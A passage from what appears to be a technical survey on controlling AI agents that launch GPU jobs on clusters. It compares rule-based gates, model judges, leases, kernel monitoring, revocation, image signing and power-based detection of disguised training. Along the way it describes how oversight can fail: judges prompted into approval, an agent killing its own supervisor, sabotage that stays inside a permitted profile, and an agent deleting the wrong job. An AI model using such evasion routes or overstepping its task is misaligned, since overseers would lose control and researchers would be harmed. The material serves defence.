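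Diamond Agent lets the model choose resources within the ceilings, and Metere's gate lets an agent ask for any size up to the cap. Metere objects to this in Diamond Agent, but the protection in both systems depends on how tightly the site has set the limits.

### A shared record of requests and grants

When a system changes the size of a request, a log may keep only the final size. *Execution Envelopes* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a standard record that keeps both the original size and the final one. The record identifies who made the request, what kind of work they wanted to run and which resources they requested. Later stages add what the system granted and where the job ran, under the same identifier, but may not alter the original request. If the request fails, the record remains, with the stage and reason for the failure added.

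If the agent asks for 8 GPUs and receives 4, a log of granted jobs would show an ordinary 4-GPU job, while Tallam's record would also show the request for 8. One such record means little, but a series of them could reveal an agent that keeps testing a limit. Recording refused requests is especially useful with Kubernetes, which does not store refused pods.

The record does not authorize anything or schedule the job, and Tallam warns against mistaking it for permission. The proposal is at an early stage. Its worked example is a model deployment rather than a training job, and Tallam, who works for an AI infrastructure company, reports no measurements.

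### Fixed rules or a second model

The gates described so far all apply fixed rules. A site could instead use a second AI model to judge each request, as the makers of the main coding agents now do for shell commands.

The argument for a model judge is that harmful and harmless actions can look the same. In *AgentTrust*, Yang (2026) gives the example of an agent that might read a stored password to fix a fault or to steal the password. A rule that matches the command's text has to treat both cases alike. On realistic actions that Yang had not used to write the rules, the rules were right 48% of the time and four model judges were right 84% to 85% of the time. Adding rules for cloud systems raised the rules' overall accuracy to 56% but did not improve it in the three categories that depended most on intent.

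Yang's rules looked for known dangerous patterns and let most other commands through. Metere's gate permits only listed programs, so it would stop many actions that Yang's rules missed. It still has the problem Yang describes, because the same command can start the researcher's fine-tuning job or an attacker's.

A judge can compare the command with what the user asked for. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses a separate agent to review commands that would go outside the coding agent's sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review and the reviewer refused 7. After these refusals, the coding agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. On synthetic tests, the reviewer refused 99.3% of actions caused by planted instructions and 90.3%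 of actions that overstepped the agent's task.

In an example from Anthropic, a user told an agent on a cluster to "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Anthropic's classifier is designed to block this, because the user had not identified that job and it might have belonged to someone else. Metere's policy, by contrast, can only allow or forbid job control as a whole.

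Metere objects to a model judge because an attacker who prompted the first model into requesting a launch may be able to prompt the judge into approving it. Metere also objects that an auditor cannot later determine the reason for the judge's decision from the policy and the command alone.

OpenAI's experience supports the first objection. Its testers found that the reviewer could sometimes be misled, and Trębacz and colleagues do not expect such a system ever to offer deterministic guarantees. They add that it does not protect against a model that hides its intent, which could make its request look harmless.

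Anthropic makes its classifier harder to manipulate by showing it only the user's messages and the agent's commands. It omits the agent's explanations and the files and web pages the agent has read, which also removes useful context. If an agent tries to cancel a job by number, for example, the classifier cannot tell whether the number came from the queue or the agent made it up. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. This is a serious weakness because judging what the user wanted is the main reason to use a model.

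The classifier also blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000. At that rate, a lab whose agents submit 160 jobs an hour would see about 15 false refusals a day, though the rate for GPU jobs could be quite different.

The second objection also has some support. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) recorded which version of a model answered each request. For one judge, a version other than the one requested handled 50 of 112 batches. A site that logs a judge's verdicts may therefore be unable to reproduce them later.

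The same paper has the best evidence for using both methods. Yang ran a set of rules and several model judges on 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. If two checks make independent mistakes, the share of harmful actions that both miss should equal the product of their separate miss rates.

| Combination | Missed by each alone | Expected if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
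| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The two judges tended to miss the same actions, so adding the second helped much less than one would expect from its accuracy. The rules and the judge missed different actions. These figures count an action as caught if a check sent it to a person for review, which helps only if that person pays attention.

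The result may not hold everywhere. The rules alone missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in the part of the test set that covered unfamiliar kinds of action. On another set, every check missed most of the harmful actions, and the mistakes of rules and judges were far less independent of each other. Yang also did not include an attacker who adapts to the checks. There is little comparable evidence for clusters. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026) notes that existing tests of agent security leave out important cluster resources and policies, and describes a benchmark, TaskBound, that is still in development.

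For a site that uses both fixed rules and a model judge, *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) suggests a sensible division: enforce exactly defined policies with fixed mechanisms, and use models for the rest. The rules would cover the number of nodes, the time limit, the account and the list of permitted programs. The judge can then check whether the job fits the researcher's request, for example whether it uses the training data the researcher named.

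*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, treats the judge model as an adviser. The model's approval can never override a rejection by the fixed rules, so an attacker who persuades it gains only what the rules already permit.

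## The case for authorizing a job throughout its run

Quotas, approvals and policy code mostly act before a job starts, when there is least to observe. The fine-tuning job might wait six hours in the queue and then run for 24, so the decision to admit it could be 30 hours old by the time it finishes. While running, `finetune.py` could download new code, open another project's files or start a second agent, and none of this would appear in the job specification. The lab might also lose its allocation, or the researcher might discover that someone has hijacked the agent.

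*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that an early decision at the gateway to an agent's tools cannot by itself guarantee that delayed execution is safe. It proposes permission that lapses unless the system renews it. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) defines this strictly, requiring each protected action to be fully authorized by a single, currently valid lease. Without the single-lease requirement, an agent with one lease to read patient records and another to publish results could combine them to publish the records.

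### Leases in Metere's system

In Metere's system, each process of a parallel job runs under a supervisor, a small program that can pause or kill it. A few separate programs, called coordinators, grant processes permission to act and keep a shared record of which ones have it.

1. Once the launch gate has allowed a job, a wrapper around the usual launch command registers each process with the coordinators and starts it under a supervisor.
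2. The supervisor sends a heartbeat every second. This is a short message that includes a sequence number and the status of a security device attached to the machine. The device signs it.
3. If the device reports no tampering, the coordinators grant a lease, which lasted 10 seconds in the tests with agents. Each heartbeat can earn only one lease, so an attacker gains nothing by replaying old ones.
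4. The supervisor checks the lease ten times a second. If the lease has lapsed, the supervisor pauses the process until a new one arrives.
5. If the device reports tampering, or an administrator removes the process from the record, the supervisor kills the process.

The supervisor counts the lease from when it sent the heartbeat and subtracts a safety margin. The process therefore stops before the lease expires by the coordinators' count, even if messages are slow.

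With four coordinators, three must sign each decision. The system can survive one crash, and an attacker who controls one coordinator cannot forge a lease. If two coordinators fail, nobody can renew a lease and every process pauses.

A program can also request permission from its supervisor before an irreversible step, such as writing a checkpoint (a saved copy of the partly trained model). If the supervisor denies the request, the program can stop before the write instead of halfway through it.

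A policy change in this system cancels every lease, and each process must obtain a new one, so the change affects running jobs, unlike a change to a Kubernetes quota. However, the conditions Metere lists for a new lease concern the process's membership, heartbeat and device, not the job's size or purpose. If a site lowered its cap to 4 GPUs, a running 8-GPU job could apparently keep obtaining leases until an administrator removed it.

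### Overhead and tests under attack

Metere ran a 16-process LAMMPS simulation with and without supervision, three times each. On CPUs, the main computation took 12.45 seconds with supervision and 12.49 without it. With a GPU, it took 5.05 seconds with supervision and 5.07 without it. These differences are within normal variation between runs. Supervision added about 3 seconds to each job, mostly at start-up. That was 21% of a 12.6-second job, but it would be less than 0.1% of an hour-long one.

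In another test, Metere killed two of the four coordinators, and all 16 agents paused within 8 seconds, along with the simulations they had started. They resumed about 2 seconds after the coordinators restarted. In a third test, Metere unplugged the security device that signed for all 16 processes of a simulation. The supervisors killed every process, the first after 293 milliseconds.

Testing also exposed a flaw in how the supervisor paused agents. The standard launcher starts a simulation in a separate session, so a signal sent to the agent's process group would have paused the agent but left its simulation running. The supervisor now finds all of a process's descendants before it sends a signal. Without this fix, a lapsed lease could stop the agent while its training job kept using the GPUs.

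All these tests ran on one computer, so they did not cover network delays or failures between nodes. The single security device could sign only about 20 messages a second. When about 28 supervisors tried to renew their leases at once, eight processes paused for about a second. Metere expects each node in a real cluster to have its own device, but has not yet tested this.

### AEGIS and behaviour profiles

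A lease in this system shows that a process may still run, but not that it is doing what the researcher wanted. AEGIS, which Li and colleagues published in November 2026, checks the job's behaviour using a method they call behavioural attestation. A monitor on each node repeatedly produces signed evidence of what an agent has done, and a central verifier compares this evidence with a profile of permitted behaviour.

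The profile has five parts:

- **Data access:** which files the agent may read or change, and how much data it may handle.
- **Network:** which addresses it may contact and how much it may send.
- **Tools:** which programs it may run.
- **Execution:** how long it may run, how much memory it may use and on which nodes.
- **Data flow:** whether it may move data between projects or share it with other agents.

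Users can write the profile, a language model can infer it from the task description, or a site can supply a template. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the Slurm job ID so an attacker cannot substitute a looser one. For the fine-tuning job, the profile might allow `finetune.py` to read the base model and the lab's dataset, write to one results directory, and run for 24 hours, with no network access.

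The monitor uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. It records six kinds of system call, or request to the kernel: opening, reading and writing files, making network connections, sending data and starting programs. By default, it reports to the verifier every second. The verifier also looks for patterns across agents, such as one agent leaving data in a shared directory for another to send out.

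The response depends on how serious the violation is:

| Violation | Response |
|---|---|
| Minor | Limit the agent's CPU and memory |
| Moderate | Withdraw its access to shared files |
| Severe | Suspend the Slurm job |
| Critical | End the job and revoke the agent's credentials |

Li and colleagues tested AEGIS on one node against four kinds of attack: instructions hidden in a data file, instructions left in a shared temporary directory, a compromised tool, and two agents working together to smuggle data out. AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials, with a median delay of about half a second. The delay depends on how often the monitor reports, and rose to 5 seconds when it reported every 10 seconds.

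The attacks had typically sent no more than 519 bytes when they were detected, mainly because their payloads were tiny. A job that could upload 1 GB a second would send about 500 MB in the half-second before detection. Stealing a 16 GB model would take 16 seconds at that rate, so AEGIS could still prevent most of the theft if Slurm acted quickly on the verdict.

In a separate controlled test, Li and colleagues switched off parts of AEGIS to see what each contributed. The constraints alone detected three of the four attacks, and adding signatures of known attacks caught the fourth, the compromised tool. Removing the limits on data volume, the checks on sensitive files or the comparison across agents also let one attack through. A profile that listed only permitted file paths caught none of the attacks.

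These results support using several kinds of constraint together. But each of the four mechanisms matched one of the four attacks, so the test is weak evidence of how they would handle an attack the designers did not anticipate. *ActPlane* (2026), which also enforces policies for agents through eBPF, was tested on 361 safety tasks. It prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without it, and increased running time by 1.9% to 8.4%. The two systems were tested differently, but 74% is probably a better guide than 100% to how such monitoring would perform on unfamiliar cases.

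### Machines and credentials an agent acquires

A running agent can also obtain new resources, such as a cloud machine, an access key or another agent. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, argue that permission to request a resource should not include permission to use whatever comes back. For example, an agent that finds the cluster full might rent a GPU machine from a cloud provider. The same permitted request could return a machine that can read only the task's data, or one with a service identity that can access much more, even if the price and receipt are identical.

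Their proposal, published in September 2026, divides the process into six steps:

1. **Propose:** the system checks whether the agent may ask for this kind of resource.
2. **Reserve:** it sets aside any budget the request needs.
3. **Dispatch:** it sends the request to the provider.
4. **Quarantine:** a broker, a trusted program between the agent and the provider, receives the resource and withholds it from the agent.
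5. **Resolve:** the broker finds out from the provider what the resource can actually do.
6. **Activate:** the system makes a new decision, taking into account everything the agent already holds.

The last step can catch problems that a spending limit would miss. A policy might let an agent hold a key for reading sensitive data or a key for publishing to the internet, but not both. It might also limit an agent to one extra worker, so the agent could not sign up for four free ones under different names. A refund would not entitle the agent to another resource, because the first one may still work after the money is returned.

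Cloud providers already do part of this. Amazon's cloud, for example, requires one permission to launch a machine and another to give it a particular role. Zhu and Wang want one rule that covers all providers and types of resource.

Zhu and Wang's reference implementation accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events in a test set and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. A check limited to the information available at admission accepted all 60, but they had designed the sequences to pass it, so this result doesn't measure how often real admission systems fail. In a test with real containers, the broker created each container without starting it, inspected its settings, and checked them again just before the start. None of the 16 unsafe attempts led to an unauthorized start.

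The containers had no network access or GPUs, and nobody has yet reported using the design in production. The design also works only if the broker controls every route. If a provider sends an access key directly to the agent, the broker has nothing left to quarantine.

### Stopping work that has spread

Withdrawing permission is useful only if the work then stops. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why the usual signs of stopping can mislead an operator:

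| Sign | What it establishes | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The service acknowledges a cancellation | It accepted or attempted the request | The underlying work and anything it started |
| The agent's process exits | That process has ended | Queued jobs, scheduled tasks and remote work |
| The issuer revokes an access token | That token no longer works | Work already accepted, and other credentials derived from the token |

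If an agent submits a fine-tuning job before someone kills the agent's process, the job stays in Slurm's queue and could start hours later. In one proposed remedy, the system stops issuing new permissions under the old authority, then places a barrier at every service that could still act on it, including the scheduler. If a service does not respond, the system reports the result as unknown, not as a successful stop.

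In their tests, an action the agent had already scheduled still went through in two runs that used only cancellation, and in one that cut off new permissions without adding barriers. It failed in both runs that used the full method. Deleting the agent's association in Slurm would be a crude barrier, but it would also stop the researcher's own jobs if the agent shares the researcher's association.

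*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that revoking access cannot bring back information that someone has already received. A 10-second delay in revoking access could therefore matter a great deal for an upload of private data, but it matters little for a training job on 8 GPUs, which uses only 80 GPU-seconds in that time.

### Software on every node

AEGIS needs privileged software on every compute node, which administrators are reluctant to add. Its monitor also added 28.3% to the running time of a worst-case test that only read files. In a controlled study of ten agents, the overhead was 0.33% for jobs that mostly computed and 3.87% for jobs that mostly moved data. Li and colleagues say that AEGIS suits sites that already control how jobs launch and how the scheduler enforces rules, and that it should be part of that infrastructure.

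Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026), in *guardscope*, list 15 routes by which an agent's action can take effect. By their analysis, five of these, including background processes and tasks handed to a scheduler, bypass every type of control above the kernel, which is a good reason to monitor from the kernel. Even a kernel monitor records a scheduled task only if the task runs on a machine it monitors, so a monitor on the login node alone would miss the fine-tuning job. Their experiments covered only four of the 15 routes and did not test the scheduler route.

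Metere avoids privileged software by running each supervisor under the user's own account, so any other program under that account can stop the supervisor. The supervised process then keeps running without a lease. The coordinators' record will show this, but nothing will pause the process. A site could run supervisors under a separate account, but that requires the privileges the design was meant to avoid. Like the launch gate, the default version therefore suits researchers better than sites that distrust them. Even a researcher needs something else to keep the agent from killing its own supervisor, such as the separate gate that Metere's system places on the agent's other commands.

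### Writing the profile

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the profile limits how well AEGIS works, and that sites with high security needs should have a person review each profile. AEGIS misses attacks if the profile is too loose and interrupts legitimate research if it is too strict. For example, an agent that finds errors in the lab's dataset might have good reason to compare it with a public copy, but the profile for the fine-tuning job allows no network access. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* lists as an open question how users should define a task's scope when the work is exploratory.

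People may also avoid deciding in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of everyday tasks. One group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. This group blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than people who approved each action, and 14.5 points less than an automated reviewer. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead.

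Researchers know more about their own jobs than these participants knew about an agent's tools, so they may write better rules. But the study suggests that asking users to write profiles could just postpone the difficult decisions. Templates are the most promising answer. A site could write and review one profile for ordinary training jobs, and users would fill in only the dataset and the results directory. This would also keep a malicious insider from writing their own permissions. Profiles inferred by a language model would take less work, but text an attacker planted in the task description might influence them.

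### False alarms and lost work

AEGIS raised no false alarms in a test of 42 harmless actions across six workflows. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. If AEGIS wrongly flagged 1% of harmless actions, it would still have about a two-in-three chance of raising no false alarms in this test. At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 harmless actions would set off about ten false alarms.

The amount of work lost to an error depends on the response. If AEGIS ended the fine-tuning job after 20 hours and the script had saved no checkpoints, the lab would lose 8 × 20 = 160 GPU-hours. With a checkpoint every hour, it would lose at most 8 GPU-hours. AEGIS's graded responses reduce the loss further, because a minor violation slows the agent down instead of ending the job.

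Pausing a job is gentler still, and the simulations in Metere's tests continued correctly after pauses of several seconds. But some communication libraries fail when a process stops responding, and for jobs that use them Metere recommends killing the job and restarting it from a checkpoint. A paused job also keeps its GPUs. The supervisor doesn't notify Slurm of the pause, so Slurm still counts the job as running, and pausing an eight-GPU job for 12 hours overnight would waste 96 GPU-hours.

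Lease length involves a similar trade-off. With 10-second leases, a short failure of the coordinators can pause every supervised job on the cluster. Jobs with 10-minute leases would keep running through most such failures, but a job that lost contact with the coordinators could run for up to ten minutes after an administrator withdrew its permission. Leases lasting minutes are probably better for most training jobs, but jobs that can send sensitive data out of the cluster need shorter ones.

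### Violations that stay inside the profile

A hijacked agent could change `finetune.py` so that it trains the model to give wrong answers on one topic. The script would still read the permitted dataset, write to the permitted directory and finish on time. Its leases would renew normally, and AEGIS would report nothing, because the six kinds of system call it records do not show what the GPUs compute.

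Monitoring from the kernel is the hardest kind to bypass, but it has no access to the user's original request or the agent's reasoning. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for securing agents' actions, describes this lack of context as the basic weakness of kernel monitoring. It therefore recommends such monitoring as a backstop to controls that have that context.

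Li and colleagues reply that hijacked agents inevitably violate their constraints at some point. This argument is most convincing when the attacker wants to steal something, because the data has to leave the cluster. Even if the profile lets the agent contact its model provider, a 100 MB limit on outgoing data would prevent it from sending out a 16 GB model that way. The argument is much weaker when the attacker wants the lab to use a corrupted model, because the job can save that model in the results directory, where the profile allows it to write. It also doesn't address honest mistakes, such as using 8 GPUs where one would do, since none of the profile's five parts covers how well a job uses its GPUs.

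## Which job properties a policy can check

AEGIS does not record what a job computes. Quotas, reviewers and policy code are similarly limited before the job starts, because they have only the submitter's word for several fields in the job specification.

### Enforced, attested and declared properties

An enforced property holds because the platform imposes it. The agent writes `--gpus-per-node=8`, but the site can rely on the number because Slurm allocates 8 GPUs and can block the job from using any others. Zheng and colleagues describe how jobs on batch systems are similarly required to state their running time up front and are then held to that limit. An agent gains nothing by understating the time, since the scheduler ends the job when the stated time is up.

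An attested property is backed by a signature or measurement from someone other than the submitter. If the site's build service signs a container image, a policy can verify the signature, so the site doesn't have to trust the agent, though it still has to trust the build service.

The submitter's statement is the only evidence for a declared property. A rule could require every Slurm script to include a comment such as "fine-tuning", but an attacker's script can include the same comment.

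No check before the run can determine in general what the program will compute, so this property belongs to a fourth group. The specification names the script, `finetune.py`, but has no field for what it will compute.

A site can move some fields from one group to another. For example, the Kyverno policy that SchedMD recommends for Slurm-bridge turns two declared annotations, the Slurm user and account, into enforced ones by overwriting them. It also writes a job name, but copies it from the Kubernetes object's name, which the submitter chose. The job name is therefore still declared, although all three values look equally official in the finished specification.

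Declared properties make logs easier to search, and a false declaration is good evidence after an incident. But a policy should not give a job anything extra because of a declared property. A site can safely put jobs labelled "low priority" later in the queue. If it gave jobs labelled "evaluation" a larger GPU limit, everyone would have a reason to use that label.

### The fine-tuning request, field by field

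The short Slurm script in the running example leaves many of these fields at their defaults. A full specification for the same job would set all of them.

| Field | Who sets it | Group | What enforces or backs it | What a pass proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU count | Agent | Enforced | Device isolation on the node | The job can reach at most 8 GPUs |
| GPU type | Agent or scheduler | Enforced | Placement on a matching node | The job runs on that model of GPU |
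| Wall time | Agent | Enforced | The scheduler, which ends the job | The job stops within 24 hours |
| Submitter | Login system | Attested | A verified credential | Whose credential arrived, not who used it |
| Account | Agent | Enforced | The scheduler's database | The job's use counts against the lab |
| Image name | Agent | Declared | Nothing; the name can point elsewhere later | The request contains an approved name |
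| Image digest | Agent | Enforced; attested if signed | A hash check when the node fetches the image | The container starts from exactly these files |
| Command | Agent | Enforced | The container runtime or Slurm | This command starts, whatever `finetune.py` contains |
| Mounts | Agent | Enforced | The container runtime and file permissions | Which directories the job can open |
| Network access | Site | Enforced | A firewall or network policy | Which addresses the job can reach |
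| Secrets | Agent and site | Enforced | Access rules for each secret | Which credentials the job receives, not how it uses them |
| Labels | Agent | Declared | Nothing, unless a policy overwrites them | The text has a permitted form |
| Stated purpose | Agent | Declared | Nothing | The agent named a permitted purpose |

The enforced rows hold only if the site has set up the enforcement. Slurm lists a program's assigned GPUs in an environment variable, but the program can ignore it. A separate setting, `ConstrainDevices`, blocks access to other GPUs, but it is off by default. In Kubernetes, a container can normally access only its assigned GPUs, but a privileged container can access the node's other hardware, so a policy should refuse privileged containers.

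Kubernetes accepts a network policy even if the cluster's network software does not implement such policies, in which case the policy blocks nothing. Slurm does not filter a job's connections, so the site depends on firewalls around its compute nodes. In either case, a test job that tries to reach a forbidden address is better evidence that access is blocked than the configuration file.

Anyone who can create a pod in a Kubernetes namespace can have that pod read any secret stored there, even without permission to read the secret directly. An agent's namespace should therefore contain only secrets that all of its jobs may use. In Slurm, a job that the agent submits under a researcher's account can read every file the researcher can, and `sbatch` by default copies the submitter's environment variables into the job, including any access keys. Giving the agent its own Slurm user and copying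 only a short list of variables would remove most of this exposure.

The example policy for Kubernetes checks the GPUs, the deadline and the image, but none of these other fields. The baseline level of Kubernetes' built-in Pod Security Standards covers some of them by rejecting privileged containers and mounts of the node's own directories. The site has to write its own rules for network access, secrets and shared storage.

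### What a signed image proves

The two image rows differ because, as the Kubernetes documentation notes, a tag can be moved to a different image but a digest is fixed. A digest doesn't show where the image came from, so signing adds that information. Sigstore, a widely used signing project, links each signature to an identity through a certificate authority and records it in a permanent public log, so signers need not guard a long-lived key. An admission controller can then refuse unsigned images. According to SUSE's *Signature verifier policies*, verifying the signatures proves that images come from their stated authors and that nobody has tampered with them.

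A rule that checks image signatures needs to name the signer it expects. If an agent can build an image and sign it with the researcher's identity, a valid signature shows only that someone or something with the researcher's login made the image, which the login check had already established. A signature from the site's build service is stronger evidence because the agent cannot produce one alone.

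Build provenance is a signed record of which platform built an image and from what source code. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification, defines three levels of provenance, and higher levels are harder to forge. In one of its examples, an attacker published a version of the browser extension The Great Suspender that did not come from the public source code. Provenance would have revealed the code actually used.

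Provenance identifies the version of the code that went into an image, but someone still has to review that code. For example, a contractor with access to the source code of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, added a change that redirected money. Provenance would have correctly traced the software to the altered code, so the suggested defence is review by a second person. The same applies to an insider or a misaligned agent that can edit the lab's repository.

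According to its documentation, SLSA does not assess code quality or cover producers who deliberately make malicious software. An image's SLSA level is independent of the levels of its dependencies. Version 1.0 also excluded compromised software that a program loads at run time.

That last exclusion matters most for machine learning. A general-purpose training image contains Python, a machine learning library such as PyTorch and the GPU drivers' supporting files. The script, base model and dataset are loaded from mounted directories after the container starts, and the script may then install more packages. An image with an approved digest could therefore run the researcher's fine-tuning job, an outside client's training run or a chatbot service. Checking the digest is worthwhile because it rules out a tampered copy of PyTorch in the image, but it gives almost no information about the job.

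A site can narrow this gap by building the script into the image, so that the digest covers it. If each build took five minutes, rebuilding for all 150 jobs in Safdar and Saadeldin's project would have taken 12.5 hours of machine time over ten weeks. That is manageable, but reviewing 150 versions of the code would take much more work.

Alternatively, the site can leave the files outside the image, extend the approval hash to cover the base model and dataset as well as the script, and verify it just before the job starts. Metere's gate already logs a hash of each batch script, so an auditor can trace a result back to its launch. Verifying the hash ensures that the job reads the approved dataset, but it can't detect corruption that predates the hash.

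### Why a program's text does not settle its behaviour

A tool that reads `finetune.py` and reports what it will do can help, but no such tool can be right about every program. By Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does.

No checker can determine for every program whether it will ever save a model to disk. If one could, it could also determine whether any program *P* finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. The checker would be applied to a new program that first simulates *P* without disk access and then saves a model. The new program saves a model only if *P* finishes, so the checker's result would show whether *P* finishes.

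The theorem concerns programs that may run forever, so it does not apply to a job with a 24-hour limit. In principle, the site could find out what the job does by running it on a copy of the data, but this would use as many GPU-hours (192) as the check was supposed to protect. The script's text is also usually incomplete, because its behavior can depend on a settings file, the dataset or a package it downloads.

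A checker can avoid the theorem's limit by rejecting any program it cannot classify. Metere's gate does this with shell commands and rejects a few scripts as a result. Ordinary research code loads libraries, reads settings and chooses functions while it runs, so a strict checker would probably reject much of it.

A language model can assess almost any script, but its assessment is not guaranteed to be correct. *Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes SchedMate, a system that uses a language model to extract the name of the job's model, the dataset and the training settings from the source code at submission. SchedMate uses these to find similar past jobs and estimate how long the new one will take. Its estimate was off by less than 100% for 85.7% of jobs, compared with 27.7% for an existing method that did not read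 the code.

The system took 9 seconds on average to read a job's code. One GPU could handle about 480 jobs an hour, so reading the roughly 6,300 jobs an hour from users of coding agents on Harvard's cluster would take about 13 of its 2,000 GPUs, which is an acceptable share. The system's accuracy is less certain, because Wang and colleagues tested it on code from users who had no reason to mislead it. A site could use such a system to flag scripts that don't match their stated purpose, and have a person review them.

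### What narrow templates recover

The site can stop accepting arbitrary programs if nobody can predict what they will do. Instead, a person writes and reviews one fine-tuning program, and the agent fills in a short form: one of five base models, one of the lab's three datasets, a learning rate within a range and a maximum number of steps. There are only 15 combinations of model and dataset, so a reviewer can consider them all in advance.

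With a template like this, the accuracy of the stated purpose doesn't depend on the agent's honesty, because the program can only fine-tune an approved model on an approved dataset. The same idea works for other services. In the worked example from Tallam, the record describes a request as a deployment. The request came through an interface for deploying models, and that is better evidence of the job's purpose than a label would be.

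The template has to stay narrow. A parameter that accepts any file path lets the agent choose any dataset, and one that accepts code lets the agent run its own code, which brings back the original problem. Templates do not guarantee a good result, since the agent can still choose a learning rate that ruins the model.

Like LARA's fixed tools, a fixed training program limits what the agent can do. It would have prevented much of Safdar and Saadeldin's research on model architectures. A sensible compromise is to set a higher limit for template jobs than for jobs that run the agent's own code. Template jobs might use up to 192 GPU-hours without approval, while the others would need a person's approval above 20 GPU-hours. The agent could then test new ideas in small jobs, and the site would examine its code only before large runs.

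### Telling training, fine-tuning and inference apart

Some policies depend on the type of work. A lab might require approval for training but not for inference (using a finished model to produce output). It is hard to tell the two apart from the job specification, because either could request 8 GPUs for 24 hours.

In *OmniPilot*, Balamurugan and Bush (2026) found the same limitation in the records of 500,000 Slurm jobs on a Harvard AI cluster. They hoped to use the records to predict how fast models would run across the whole cluster, but could not because the scheduler's data described how a job used a GPU but not what workload it ran.

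Hardware measurements taken during the run are much more informative. Training repeatedly updates the model's weights, which takes extra computation and produces a recognizable pattern of power use. Several 2026 studies used such measurements to identify training, and also tested them on deliberately disguised training.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine counters built into NVIDIA GPUs, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to data-centre hardware. Reading the counters does not slow the job or reveal its data.

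In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 GPU. They recorded 930 five-second samples of ordinary work, covering 17 language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI, and tested a workload classifier on models it had not been trained on.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used similar equipment to check instead whether the GPU is doing the work its operator declared. The detector learns only from recordings of declared work, here inference and an idle GPU, so it needs no examples of training workloads. It raises an alarm at anything other than the declared work.

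*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looks for the rhythm of training in a whole facility's power use, using only simulated data.

| Study | Ordinary work | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy | 95.2% on average for unfamiliar disguises; 43–87% for the hardest |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy | At least 99% for three disguises; 48–88% for the fourth, or at least 98% with an added rule |
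| Kimpson | One alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work | At least 99.9% of five-second windows |
| Kimpson and colleagues, whole facility | At least 96% of training found, with 1% false alarms | In the worst case, up to 73% of five-minute windows missed, but at least 87% of day-long runs caught |

These are strong results for undisguised work, and disguising it made training less efficient. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28% to 69%. The disguise that worked best against the facility meter required 93% to 267% more computation to train a small model equally well.

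The figures for disguised training are less reliable. Rahman and Tajdari's worst results came from disguises designed with access to an earlier version of the classifier, and accuracy rose to 100% once the new classifier was trained on examples of them. Kimpson's near-perfect result comes from one GPU and one small model, with disguises that nobody had adapted to the detector. The low false-alarm rate is also weak evidence, because the GPU was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours and the test included only about half an hour of declared inference.

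Small error rates matter when a job runs all day. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, which mostly used 30-second windows, wrongly flagged about 3% of readings from work other than training. A 24-hour inference job has 2,880 such windows, so at that rate it would set off about 88 false alarms. A site should therefore combine many readings before it acts on a job.

Ordinary monitoring can also understate GPU activity. Balamurugan and Bush's system sampled activity once a minute and averaged it over whole jobs, including start-up. Counting only the time when a model was serving requests raised measured activity from 21% to 51%.

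Most of this research assumes a regulator who distrusts the owner of the computers. A cluster operator worried about agents has an easier task because it owns the nodes and can read the counters itself. Rahman and Tajdari also consider this case, in which the user controls only the software inside the job. Sites that rent machines have less assurance. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores measurements for cases where neither the host computer nor the GPU can be trusted.

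### What the measurements leave out

Even a perfect classifier of this kind would be of very little use in the running example. Rahman and Tajdari classify fine-tuning as training, as do Gargiulo and Kulp, and neither pair tried to distinguish it from training a model from scratch. If a hijacked agent trained an attacker's model instead of the researcher's, the classifier would label the job as training either way.

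The subject of a job's work is even harder to detect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) predicts that a model would produce very similar chip activity whether it was answering questions about sports or cybersecurity. Measurements of chip activity are therefore most useful when the policy forbids a whole type of work, such as training on nodes reserved for inference.

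Kimpson's approach could detect any departure from declared work, but it needs recordings of everything the site permits. When the recordings lacked one stage of ordinary inference, the detector flagged all of that work. With recordings from only a single day, it flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days. The approach suits an inference service that runs unchanged for months, but it would be impractical for a research agent whose next job is always new.

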